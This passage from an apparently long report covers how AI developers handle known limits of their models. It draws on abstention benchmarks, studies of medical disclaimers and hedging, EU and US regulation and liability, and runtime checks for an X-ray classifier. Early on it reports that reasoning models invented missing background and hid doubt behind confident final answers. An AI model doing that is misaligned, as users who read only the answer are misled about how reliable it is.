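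### How often models abstain when they should

AbstentionBench measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have, using over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. The researchers made some of the incomplete questions by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science questions.

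Some models abstained almost every time on a dataset of questions with no known answer, but models almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. It reduced abstention even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy on ordinary questions. Reasoning models often made up background information that was missing from the question. Some models' intermediate steps included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite, so a user who read only the answer would not see the doubt.

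A system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever sets up the chatbot, helped. When it described the situations in which the model should not answer, models abstained more often without refusing many more answerable questions. This is a cheap measure for a company that builds a product on someone else's model. (A small language model did the scoring and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The models it scored are also well over a year old.)

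Newer models don't necessarily do better when the right answer is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 19%, but GPT-5's average confidence was 69%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's lower confidence could make its wrong answers easier to filter out, but a developer who looked only at how often each model abstained would miss this difference.

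Progress on factual questions has been rapid. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises models for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, and the best scored 13. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the new version.

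Most of that score comes from knowing the answers rather than declining to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that fraction was only 4%. This error rate is also misleading on its own, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate. A buyer needs to see both the share of questions a model answers correctly and the share it gets wrong.

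### Languages with little training text

The closest equivalent to the child's X-ray is a question in a language or dialect with little written material online. If a language has less text, more facts will appear in that text only once or not at all, and Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that models would then invent more answers. Models can carry some knowledge over from other languages, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A model may also misread a dialect word for a symptom and then give a fluent answer about the wrong illness.

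*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studied 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. It rated roughly one in five as high-risk when the responses were scored in isolation, and safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded the models. These figures can't show how much of the risk comes from language, since countries also differ in what people ask and in the care they can get. To measure that, researchers would have to ask a model the same questions in several languages and dialects and compare its errors and abstentions.

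Language is one of the few limits that a chatbot's developer can check much as the X-ray developer checks age. The developer can publish a list of tested languages, and software can usually identify a message's language easily. If the language isn't on the list, the software could show a warning in that language or pass the question to a human who speaks it. Dialects and messages that mix languages are harder to identify, and the model may be least reliable on them.

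### A system card, a fixed line or a warning about one answer

A chatbot's developer can express caution in three places. For the dog owner, they look like this:

| Form of caution | What the owner learns | Does it single out this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How often the model was wrong on the developer's tests, if the owner looks it up | No |
| Fixed line | "This chatbot can make mistakes", under every answer | No |
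| Warning about the answer | "The dose depends on your dog's weight, which you haven't told me" | Yes, if the model notices the gap |

The system card is mainly useful to a company choosing between models. A dog owner can't use an error rate of 26% on obscure facts to judge whether this dose is right, or even how often the model gets doses wrong. Some documented limits are more specific. If the card gives the date the training text ends, software can search the web whenever a question concerns later events, which is safer than relying on the model to abstain. On one AbstentionBench dataset of questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, more accurate models tended to abstain less.

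A fixed line costs nothing, but it has the weakness of any standing disclaimer, since it is the same under every answer.

Models can also write disclaimers into their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that these had become rare. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4%, 7.5% and then 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without one could still have been cautious.

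For questions about medical images, the paper reports a similar fall, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Its results for individual models don't fit the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, while the other three 2025 models almost never included them. Averaging the four models gives about 10%, so the decline was probably much smaller than reported.

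More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers with images. The researchers consider this a safety concern because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. But it could also be reasonable for models that make fewer errors to include fewer disclaimers. The study can't settle this because the researchers didn't test whether disclaimers change what people do.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 11% contained a disclaimer, while 85% advised seeing a professional. The second figure may be too high, since human coders found such advice in 74% of a sample and the counting software found it in 85%. Twenty-one models used disclaimers in under 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus used them in 91%. There was no clear trend from older to newer models.

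The two studies aren't comparable, so this doesn't show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on mental health. Flathers and colleagues found them in 24% or fewer, depending on who seemed to be asking. The rate evidently depends heavily on the questions.

Models also recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% when the same case was written as a clinician's note. Less caution makes sense if the writer is a clinician, but a model can only infer that from the wording.

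Many answers in this study did contain specific warnings. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalised anxiety, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't a first choice. Such warnings are more useful than "I am not a doctor", but they concern the drug's risks, and readers can't use them to judge how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### How the wording of doubt changes reliance

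People respond strongly to expressions of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between phrases expressing doubt and those expressing certainty is far too large to be explained that way.

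In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

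| Participants | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't significant on these measures either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for hedging than for wording the hedge in the first person.

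Even when the AI hedged, people who used it did no better than people without it, 93% of whom searched the web themselves. This partly reflects the AI's poor record. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, making people more sceptical could easily have lowered their accuracy.

The researchers attached the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges may have made people more careful in general without helping them pick out the bad answers. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more, but placing them would require a reliable signal of which answers are wrong. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence in the legal test would have been a poor signal without a carefully chosen threshold, because most of its wrong picks would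 have sounded confident.

First-person hedges may also lose a developer some users. People who saw them rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to prefer impersonal wording, although the evidence that it improves decisions is weaker.

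## What do regulators and liability law expect of developers?

Commercial interests don't always favour caution, so whether a developer builds a check or only documents the limitation also depends on the law. Much of that law follows an old ranking from safety engineering, which says a manufacturer should first design hazards out of the product, then guard against any that remain, and only then warn people about them, since a warning works only if people heed it.

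Under this ranking, the developer of the X-ray classifier should first try to fix its errors on infants by retraining it on children's scans until it classifies them well. If that isn't feasible, the developer should add a runtime check that withholds the score, with the age limit in the manual as the last option.

### The ranking in European safety rules

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lists three ways to control a risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and information for safety, with training where appropriate. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers in Europe and the United States commonly use it to show that they meet legal requirements.

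The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes the same order compulsory. Manufacturers must first reduce risks as far as possible through safe design, second take protective measures against risks they cannot eliminate, "including alarms if necessary", and third provide warnings and contraindications. A message that appears only when the software detects a two-year-old is arguably an alarm and so part of the second step, while the same words in the manual belong to the third.

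A manufacturer can't avoid these duties just by declaring a tool unsuitable for children, because the regulation also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can easily foresee a doctor in a busy emergency department running software meant for adults on a child's scan, particularly if the software gives no warning.

"As far as possible" limits what the manufacturer must do, because it means without worsening the balance between benefits and risks. Shin and colleagues tested software that correctly read most scans of children over two, so a manufacturer could argue that a warning is better for these children than a withheld score. A regulator might reply that benefits to patients outside the intended purpose don't count.

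Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a similar structure. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", add control measures for risks they cannot eliminate, and inform users. Unlike the device regulation, the article doesn't expressly rank these steps, but the wording of the second implies an order of priority. Developers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

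### What the AI Act requires, article by article

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as most diagnostic software. The second is AI for uses listed in an annex, including credit scoring, recruitment and marking exams.

| Article | What the developer must do | What the Act leaves open |
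|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and look for gaps and biases | How representative is sufficient |
| 13, instructions | State the system's accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks | Results for particular groups and specifications for input data, which the developer gives only "when appropriate" |
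| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it | Whether the safeguards are in the software or in the user's procedures |
| 15, robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Backup or fail-safe plans, which the Act mentions only as something developers "may" use |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the developer's own data, which must be representative enough for the system's intended purpose. A developer who sells a classifier for adults doesn't need children's scans. Stating a narrow purpose therefore makes compliance cheaper, which gives developers a reason to exclude groups that are hard to collect data on.

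The Act deals with unrepresentative input data in Article 26, which covers organisations that use AI. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so the legal duty to check inputs falls on the hospital rather than the developer. But the hospital can fulfil this duty only if it knows what inputs the system can handle, and the developer has to specify them only "when appropriate". A developer would find it hard to argue that an age limit isn't appropriate information.

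Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. The developer must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. For example, the developer could display a warning beside the score, or specify that a radiologist at the hospital must read every infant's scan.

The Act comes closest to describing a runtime check in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain it. One recital gives the example of mechanisms that safely interrupt a system's operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. An X-ray classifier that withholds its score on a two-year-old's X-ray fits this description. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties.

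The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 9 to 15 would not apply to them directly. Under that proposal, the X-ray classifier's developer would mainly have to follow device law, which states the ranking more firmly.

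General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that took effect in August 2025 and rely heavily on documentation. Developers must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers don't have to supply a check that spots unreliable answers, but a company that turns the model into a high-risk system takes on the duties in the table.

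### Could documentation alone satisfy the Act?

A developer could reasonably argue that documenting limitations is enough, because none of these articles explicitly requires a runtime check. Article 9 accepts information as one way to manage risk, Article 14 lets the developer leave some safeguards to the hospital, and Article 15 makes fail-safe plans optional.

The phrase "as far as technically feasible" weakens this case. Information is meant for the risks that remain after design and control measures, so the developer has to explain why those measures were not enough or not possible, and that explanation depends on the type of limitation.

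A developer who leaves out a simple age check would struggle to argue that the check was infeasible. If a limit doesn't show up in the input data, such as a lack of testing in rural clinics, documenting it is probably the best the developer can do.

Checks that judge the image itself fall between these cases. They are technically feasible in that anyone can install one, but Li and colleagues found that common scores missed most unfamiliar photographs. If the developer has tested such a check and found that it catches few errors and raises many false alarms, the test report is a good defence for relying on documentation. Without a test, the developer is only assuming that the check would perform poorly.

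Documentation alone could therefore satisfy the Act for some limits of a tool, but probably not for limits that software can detect cheaply and reliably. Technical standards may eventually make the boundary clearer. The penalties are large enough to matter, since a developer who breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.)

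### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

The United States has required documentation for one type of tool but is about to stop. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software.

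In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which covered predictive tools in that software, such as sepsis alerts. It defined these tools as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data", as quoted in the National Law Review. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

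The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists attributes that developers had to describe in plain language, including a tool's intended use, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, and use of demographic data. Developers could put the description behind a link. They also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. The attributes were information only, so software could list an out-of-scope use and still score a patient to whom that use applied.

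ONC proposed dropping both requirements in December 2025. It cited President Trump's executive orders on AI and gave four further reasons, in the Federal Register (2025):

- **Nobody seemed to use the information.** Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed an attribute.
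- **The expected benefits had not appeared.** ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but had found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals choose or use AI.
- **The rule was uneven.** It applied to certified health record software but not to other companies that sell similar AI.
- **It discouraged innovation.** Developers had told ONC that the requirements were a burden.

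ONC had little evidence for its first two reasons. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and ONC cited no study of whether people used them. Its claim about clinicians came from a letter by the developers' trade association. But the claim is plausible, and supporters of the rule could not point to good evidence that the rule worked either.

The unevenness was a flaw, because a hospital that bought a sepsis model from a company outside the certification programme had no right under this rule to the same information. But this could equally be a reason to extend the requirement, although ONC said it had no legal power to do so.

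### The objections, and what replaces the rule

In a letter to ONC, the California Department of Justice (2026) answered each of the agency's reasons. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, began an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased, and that they knew little about how vendors had built their models. He argued that if clinicians found the attributes hard to use, ONC should improve them rather than abolish them.

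Bonta also cited a survey by CHAI, the health AI coalition, in which about 90% of the more than 150 members who responded rated AI transparency as important. The survey suggests that respondents want the information, but it doesn't show that they use it. The letter gives no example of a hospital that rejected a tool or restricted its use because of an attribute. Since the inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became available, the hospitals' complaints are better evidence that a problem existed than that the attributes solve it.

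His argument about discrimination law is stronger. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use variables such as race, sex or age. The attributes included this information. Without them, the hospital still has this duty, but the developer no longer has to supply the information the hospital needs.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The agency had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it dropped 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The rule still removed the AI attributes and the duty to manage risks. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

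*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives an estimated $1.55 billion in savings for the whole rule. Supporters of the repeal can cite this figure, but it doesn't show how much the AI requirements cost.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were never clinicians at the bedside but the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. This objection is hard to answer, because such staff need the information once, before purchase, and have time to read it. (ONC had anticipated it to some extent, having said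 in its proposal that it no longer believed the attributes were valuable to healthcare organisations.)

Many decision tools in health records also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For these tools, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and with every update, and to monitor the tools themselves. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to monitor the tools, although its patients may differ most from those in the developer's data.

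The blog's example of what monitoring can reveal is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. The AI may have performed poorly, or the system may have worked as intended by passing doubtful requests to people. Outsiders could raise this question only because there were records of both the AI's and the clinicians' decisions.

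### What the FDA recommends

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that counts as a medical device. It recommends that developers test a device on data that represent its intended patients and report results for important subgroups. It also recommends labels that describe the model's inputs, training data, performance and known limitations, and includes a sample model card. Under the guidance, developers should also have ways to detect a decline in performance after release, including one caused by changes in the input data.

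The guidance deals with unsuitable inputs mainly through risk analysis, labelling and monitoring, and doesn't prescribe a particular runtime check. FDA guidance isn't binding even in final form, though a developer who ignores it can expect more questions when seeking clearance.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The agency is seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, among other topics. The paper creates no duties, so developers of these devices have no firm rules for now.

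American doctors may generally use a device outside its approved purpose if they judge it right for the patient. A label reading "for patients aged 19 or older" therefore informs doctors but does not bind them. A check that withholds the score takes away a choice the law leaves to doctors, which is one reason to prefer a warning where the tool is often right.

### When an injured patient sues in the United States

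After a product hurts someone, courts look first at its design. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk can't instead rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, because some users never see the warning, don't pay attention or see no reason to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

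The Supreme Court of Texas applied this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, and it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mistake and included a picture of the danger. The court still upheld a finding of defective design, because the manufacturer could have used a safer bead, the reinforced edge that grips the rim. The mechanic had exceeded a documented limitation, much like a doctor who runs software designed for adults on an infant.

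The previous *Restatement*, from 1965, was more favorable to sellers who relied on documentation. A seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. State courts can follow either version.

Several features of medical AI could keep a case from getting that far. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. For prescription devices, the 1998 *Restatement* has a much narrower test, under which a design is defective only if informed doctors would not use it for any class of patients. Software that helps adults would pass even if it reads infants' scans badly, but many courts have rejected this test. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that have gone through the FDA's strictest review, although most AI devices go through a less strict review that gives their makers less protection.

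A patient who overcomes these obstacles must still show that the missing check would probably have prevented the injury. This is simple for an age rule if the file contained the correct age, but much harder for a statistical detector. Common detectors missed most unfamiliar photographs in tests, so a developer could argue that one would probably have missed the patient's scan too. Developers therefore face the most legal pressure to add the simplest checks.

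### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, except free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its warnings, instructions, design and reasonably foreseeable use. But according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

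If a defect and a third party's error together cause an injury, the third party's error doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. So a developer can't reduce a child's compensation by showing that the doctor ignored the manual, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

Under the directive, courts also presume that a product was defective if a patient shows that the developer broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The developer then has to prove otherwise. Courts can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A developer who skipped the steps required by the Medical Device Regulation, or by the AI Act once its duties apply, would therefore be in a weaker position in court as well as with the regulator.

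Documenting a limitation can even weaken a developer's legal defence. In most cases, a developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A manual that describes the tool's errors on infants rules out that defence, because it proves that the developer knew about them. Hiding the limitation would be far worse, since it would add a failure to warn. But a developer who publishes a known weakness should be able to explain why the design doesn't address it.

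The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data. It doesn't cover someone wrongly refused a loan because the bank's model was trained on data from few similar applicants. That person would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

### Whether a check that fails makes matters worse

Some developers may worry, with some reason, that an imperfect check will expose them to more legal claims than no check. A doctor who believes that the software screens out infants may stop looking at the date of birth, and under American law, someone who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly if others rely on it. A check for infants also shows that checks are feasible, so a claimant could ask why the developer didn't add one for portable scanners.

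The check itself could be the product, like the separate image comparison that Coleman proposed. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the EU directive requires courts to consider any failure to do so. The seller of such a check would therefore need to state very clearly how many unsuitable images it misses.

Even so, an imperfect check can prevent far more harm than it causes. In the earlier example, the classifier misreads 75 of the hospital's 300 infant scans a year. A check that catches 80% of these errors would withhold about 60 wrong scores and leave 15 on display. Even if doctors then trusted the software completely and caught none of the 15, fewer errors would go uncorrected than before, as long as the doctors had been catching fewer than 60 of the 75 themselves. This assumes that someone competent reads the scans whose scores are withheld. The developer would probably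 face fewer claims, though each one might be stronger because the patient could point to a safeguard that failed.

Developers also have little reason to fear that adding a check after a patient is injured will be used to prove that the earlier design was defective. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prohibit this, although a patient can use the added check as evidence that it was feasible if the developer disputes that.

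A check that only writes to a log may be the riskiest choice. If the software records that a two-year-old patient is outside the tested age range, then displays "pneumonia, 91%" without a warning, the child's lawyer would have a dated record that the developer's own code had detected the problem. A developer who collects such flags to study them should review them promptly and have a plan for acting on the findings.

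There appears to be no reported judgment on whether an AI tool is defective because it lacks a check for unsuitable inputs. Courts also haven't settled how accurate a detector must be before a developer is expected to include it, or whether withholding a correct score can be a defect. The last question could matter in a hospital at night, where a patient might be harmed because the software gave no answer and nobody else was available to give one.

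## How can a documented limit be turned into a runtime check?

To turn a sentence in the manual into code, a developer has to choose something the software can measure, set a boundary, and decide what happens when the measurement is missing. Suppose the manual for the X-ray classifier lists five limits:

| Limit in the manual | Possible check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults only" | Compare the age in the image file with the limit of 19 | Files with a missing or wrong age |
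| "Fixed scanners only" | Look up the scanner on an approved list, then examine the image | Portable scans that look like fixed ones |
| "Adequate exposure" | Measure exposure and image quality | Faults the measurements don't cover |
| "Tested where 10% of patients are ill" | Count the classifier's alarms over several hundred patients | Any single patient |
| "Trained on radiologists' readings, which miss early disease" | None | Every early case |

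### Encoding the five limits

To check an "adults only" limit, the software calculates the patient's age on the day of the scan and flags anyone under 19. Most of the work is handling missing ages. One cause, according to *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, is that removing patients' identities can also remove fields that software needs later. The rule therefore needs a third result, "age unknown". Treating these patients as adults would let some infants through, while treating them as children would have meant refusing 84% of the Hanoi scans described earlier. Asking the radiographer to type in the age avoids both problems and takes a few seconds.

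To enforce a limit such as "fixed scanners only", each hospital can list its approved machines. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a hospital that did this for three AI tools. Its software sent an image to a tool only if the scanner's name was on a list of pilot scanners and the file had the right image type and examination description. A list of approved scanners is safer than a list of banned ones because a newly bought machine stays blocked until someone approves it.

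An image check can catch errors in the list. Radiographers usually take portable chest scans from front to back, and scans on fixed machines from back to front. The file often doesn't record the direction. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found it in the series description of only 56.5% of 22,274 files, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have mislabeled a side view as frontal. Software can identify the direction from the image almost perfectly, according to *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*. But direction is only a rough sign of a portable scanner, since radiographers also take front-to-back scans of weak patients on fixed machines, so the tool should respond to a mismatch by asking the user rather than refusing the scan.

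A runtime check for "adequate exposure" needs a numerical threshold. Many X-ray machines record a deviation index, which is 10 × log₁₀(actual exposure / target exposure). A value of 0 is on target, +3 is about twice the target and −3 is about half. The developer can measure the classifier's accuracy at different values and set the threshold where accuracy starts to fall.

A quality gate can then check the image for other faults, but how well it works depends on the type of fault. Selby and colleagues built a free tool that passed 96.7% of good images but caught only 34.0% of poor ones (95% CI 28.8% to 39.6%), mainly because it missed scratches and dead pixels. When they excluded images with those faults, the tool caught all the remaining poor images, such as blurred or low-contrast ones (95% CI 97.0% to 100%).

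The fourth limit concerns a population, so the software has to count the classifier's alarms. If 10% of patients are ill, the classifier should flag about 90 of every 500 scans, give or take 17. A count well outside that range is a reason for the hospital to investigate, but it doesn't justify a warning on one patient's scan.

No runtime check can enforce the fifth limit. If radiologists labelled scans with early pneumonia as normal, the classifier learned to do the same. A new scan of this kind resembles the training data, has good exposure and gets a confident "normal", so it passes every check. A CT scan or the patient's condition a week later might reveal the mistake, but neither is available when the doctor runs the tool.

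Limits must therefore stay in the documentation if they concern how the developer chose the labels, what the score means, which decisions it should inform, or gaps in testing that can't be detected from the input. The documentation should also include the limits that the software checks, for the benefit of buyers.

Writing limits as code can also expose errors in the documentation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Its stated operating conditions include a range of positions and angles for the aircraft. When the researchers checked the 12,212 training images against that range, only 64% fell within it. They couldn't check other conditions, such as clear weather, because the image records didn't include them.

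### Systems that join documentation and checks

Some documentation frameworks already call for a way to alert users to incompatible inputs, according to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025). A practical first step is to store the limits in a file that software can read. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes generating such a file automatically whenever developers build a new version, so that runtime checks can take their values directly from the documentation.

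*PAC Studio Machine Learning* (Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu, July 2026) describes a similar approach in a program that helps physicists analyse measurements of the electric and magnetic fields around radioactive atoms in a solid. Users first choose the ranges a model should learn, such as electric interaction frequencies from 20 to 180 MHz. The program then generates artificial measurements within those ranges, trains the model on them and saves the ranges in the model's card.

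When a user analyses a real measurement, the program can compare the requested settings with the card and warn about a mismatch. For example, it can warn a user who assumes that the atoms have four kinds of surroundings when the training data had at most three. If an older model's card is incomplete, the program reconstructs what it can and marks the card as unverified.

Because the check reads the card, the two can't easily become inconsistent. But the check examines only what the user requests, so it can miss an unsuitable sample. Atoms with a true frequency of 250 MHz could pass, because the user doesn't know that frequency before running the model. Dang and colleagues tested the model's predictions on artificial data and demonstrated the program on two real measurements, but they report no test of whether users notice or follow the warnings.

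Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a separate file of rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments. Each rule states an action and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person. Software checks the rules before the agent acts. One example governs an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care:

- **Allow** a suggestion if the vital signs are present, the risk score is below 0.6, confidence is at least 0.8 and there are no red-flag symptoms.
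- **Send to a person** if a vital sign is missing, confidence is below 0.8, there is a red-flag symptom, or a patient aged 65 or over has chest pain.
- **Deny** every diagnosis or prescription.

One more line of code could enforce the X-ray tool's age limit by sending the scan to a radiologist if the patient is under 19 or their age is unknown.

A validator checks that each file is complete and consistently formatted, but it can't determine whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold or whether the rules cover every patient. None of the rules above applies to a 40-year-old with complete vital signs, no red flags, a risk score of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9. Two of them conflict for a 70-year-old with chest pain who otherwise meets the conditions for a suggestion. The paper includes only some of the rules, so the full file may resolve both cases. Mavračić checked the files using the validator and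 worked examples, but reports no trial with users or in live operation.

Uncertainty wrappers give a probability instead of a yes or no. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, designed them to wrap a finished model without changing it. One part estimates the chance that an input is outside the intended scope. It could use a car's GPS position, for example, to check that a traffic-sign reader meant for Germany is being used there. Another part sorts inputs by conditions such as rain or darkness and assigns each group a cautious estimate of the error rate.

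Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain how scope affects the overall risk. If *e* is the error rate within the scope and *s* is the chance of being outside it, then

chance of failure ≤ e(1 − s) + s.

The formula counts every out-of-scope input as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. In the example, the sign reader may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. If 0.05% of inputs are out of scope, the sign reader must miss no more than about 0.15% without a warning in tests on German roads.

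This precaution is reasonable for a car but would be far too pessimistic for older children's X-rays, most of which Shin and colleagues' software read correctly. The value of *s* also depends partly on expert judgement.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tried a wrapper on models that identify cell types in blood, using samples from 100 healthy donors. The wrapper's estimates tended to be less certain for samples where the models' cell counts were off, although it caught only part of the problem in one sample. However, the researchers left out the scope part, which would enforce a documented limit, because every sample was in scope. They also didn't test how laboratory staff would use the estimates.

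### Testing a check

To test the check, a developer needs data that wasn't used to build it or set its threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of in-scope inputs that the check flags, and the catch rate is the share of out-of-scope inputs that it flags. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends also collecting borderline cases. For the X-ray tool, these could include scans of 18-year-olds and slightly underexposed scans.

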